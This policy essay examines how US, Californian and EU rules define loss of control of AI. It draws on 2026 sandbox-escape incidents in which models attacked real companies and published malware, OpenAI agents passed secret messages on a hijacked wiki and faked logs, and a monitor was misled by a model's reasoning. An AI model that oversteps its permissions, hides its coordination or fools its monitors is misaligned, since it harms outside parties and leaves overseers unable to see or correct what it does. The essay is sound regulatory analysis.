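The federal government selects models by their hacking ability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order signed on June 2, requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

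Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail it, but they also can't tell from the public text whether their model is covered and have to ask. That is tolerable while the programme is voluntary but would be a serious defect in a law with fines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria narrowly. The order can reach a model still in development, but the 30-day window makes little sense for a model that its developer never intends to share. The order also selects models by skill rather than disobedience, so it would cover an obedient model that is very good at hacking but miss a disobedient one with average skills.

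Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially improve itself in ways that could escape human control. AI that someone could easily modify to do all three also counts. Pistillo (2025), a researcher at Apollo, lists the bill with SB 53 and the EU code as texts that address loss of control.

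The bill's definition refers to "most" tasks, while the House of Lords Library describes superintelligent AI as a hypothetical system that could outcompete people in *all* cognitive tasks. A model that beats people at 90 out of 100 tasks meets that part of the bill's definition but not the Library's. Neither lists the tasks, so a developer could change the result by splitting one task into five. The bill's testing duty depends on a compute threshold instead, which seems wise. The term "superintelligence" has also become less useful for legislators since the government started calling all AI "Super Intelligence".

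### What happened in the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The models were looking for the test's answers. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September.

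All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with access.

| Claude model | Status | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Unfinished | Broke into outside systems | It tried repeatedly to abort the task but carried on |
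| Opus 4.7 | Production model | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | It decided the company was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Production model | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Research model | Internal only | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped when it realised the target was real |

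Anthropic says it regularly runs these exercises before release, so the two production models may not have been on sale yet. The other two were not products. A law that applied only after release could have covered none of the four.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described them that way only about 1% of the time.

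In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often. It abandoned that route only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

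Any definition that depends on what a model believes or intends is hard to apply consistently. The company that built the models had full access to them, yet it reached different conclusions from the same logs in July and September. An outside official with less access would probably find it even harder to judge.

The incidents show that a model can do real damage while pursuing an assigned task, by means its developer never intended. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, so the incidents don't confirm the fear of an agent that schemes to seize its own reward.

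### Which reporting duties applied

Three of the four kinds of incident in California's law didn't apply because nobody died or was injured and the losses were far below $1 billion. The fourth kind involves deception, and Anthropic says that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions, so the incidents probably don't qualify.

The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. The law has a category for deception, and its exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the law too narrowly when it reports that the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

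Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought deception was arguable but hard to establish from the public facts. Better evidence emerged later, when Mission Local reported METR's finding that OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique on any ordinary reading. The attack must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest part to satisfy because the damage was so limited. Yet an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three things on the law's list, and a model that carries out a small attack might later carry out a larger one.

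The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to Politico reporting cited in TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and later asked the state to strengthen the law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed that bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

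Europe received more information. A Commission official said on July 31 that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. It is less clear whether they had to. The code sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the underlying legal duties begin only when a model is on the market. OpenAI said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

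The wiki in that headline was a dormant German site that OpenAI's agents occupied for two months, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. For risks related to alignment, two months of secret coordination between agents seems at least as important as a small theft.

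A wider definition wouldn't help with incidents that nobody notices. Outside researchers found the wiki, and Anthropic's earliest incident took place in January but went undetected until August. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have begun until then, and it may give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

"Loss of control" also fails to describe some misbehaviour. In a UK AI Security Institute test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions using internet access that the testers had deliberately given it, so it hadn't escaped from anything. Arnold and Llerena suggest that deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report but not necessary, and that developers should also report events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. This rule would have covered nearly all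 the summer's incidents without anyone having to determine what the models intended.

### Could a regulator test for misalignment?

Developers can measure some dangerous abilities before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had found its upcoming Astra model crossed a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and had paused some internal work on it. A regulator could plausibly require such a test and repeat it, because a model that succeeds at a difficult attack has the skill, though a failure is less conclusive.

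Measuring a model's tendency to misbehave is much harder. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In its first search of 141,006 real test records, Anthropic found only six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the records cover several models and many runs may have had no open route to the internet. But they show how much the result depends on the test. If a law covered any model that "misbehaves in more than 1% of tests", its coverage would depend largely on who designs the tests.

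The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said they believed the situation was fake, which it was. They might behave better in real situations, or they might wrongly decide that those are fake too, as Mythos 5 seemed to do. A model could also notice that it is being tested and behave unusually well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists changing behaviour under evaluation as a warning sign.

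Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten new models has a dangerous tendency and that harmless models always pass. If the test exposes 90% of the dangerous models, a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If most dangerous models recognise the test and it exposes only 20% of them, that chance is 8.2%, not much below the original 10%.

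Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe either.

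So a regulator could reasonably bring a model into scope because of a bad result, but shouldn't exempt one for a good result. It would be safer to base a law's basic scope on things an official can inspect, such as which systems an agent can reach, what it may do without approval and how quickly someone can stop it. Pistillo recommends controlling the setting in which a company uses an AI, along with its tools and permissions. The OCC already asks examiners to consider how far a bank has handed actions over to software. Permissions are an imperfect guide too, since OpenAI's agents gained internet access that nobody had granted them, but an inspector can at least compare the written permissions with the logs.

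### Sorting the five test systems

| System | Long-term planning agent? | SB 53's duties on catastrophic risk? | EU duties on loss of control? | Covered by the June 2026 order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: interest spreadsheet | No | No | No | No |
| B: credit scorecard | No | No | No | No |
| C: rules-based payments agent | Probably not | No | No | No |
| D: distilled agent | Yes, if its teacher was one | Probably not | Probably not, unless the Commission designates it | Only if it is a very good hacker |
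| E: in-house frontier model | Probably | Yes, and more of them for a large developer | Arguably, once staff put it to work | Possibly, if it is a good enough hacker |

The spreadsheet and the scorecard fall outside every definition here, since neither acts or plans.

The payments agent follows fixed rules instead of comparing plans. Osogami's approach might still cover it, because the agent can make a long series of payments without anyone approving or checking them. But it would be an odd target for a law about loss of control, since a programmer can read its rules and see what it will do.

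A definition based on planning improves coverage most for the distilled agent, because Cohen and colleagues include software that imitates a trained planner. The ban would still apply only if regulators judged the agent capable enough, and a resource threshold that didn't count the resources used to train its teacher could exclude it. SB 53 probably doesn't cover the agent, so if it broke into 15 companies, its developer would be "encouraged, but not required" to report the break-ins to California.

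Most of these definitions are aimed at in-house frontier models, and California law, as written, now covers them fairly well. But if such a model passed secret messages for two months and hurt nobody, its developer could still argue that it had no duty to report this.
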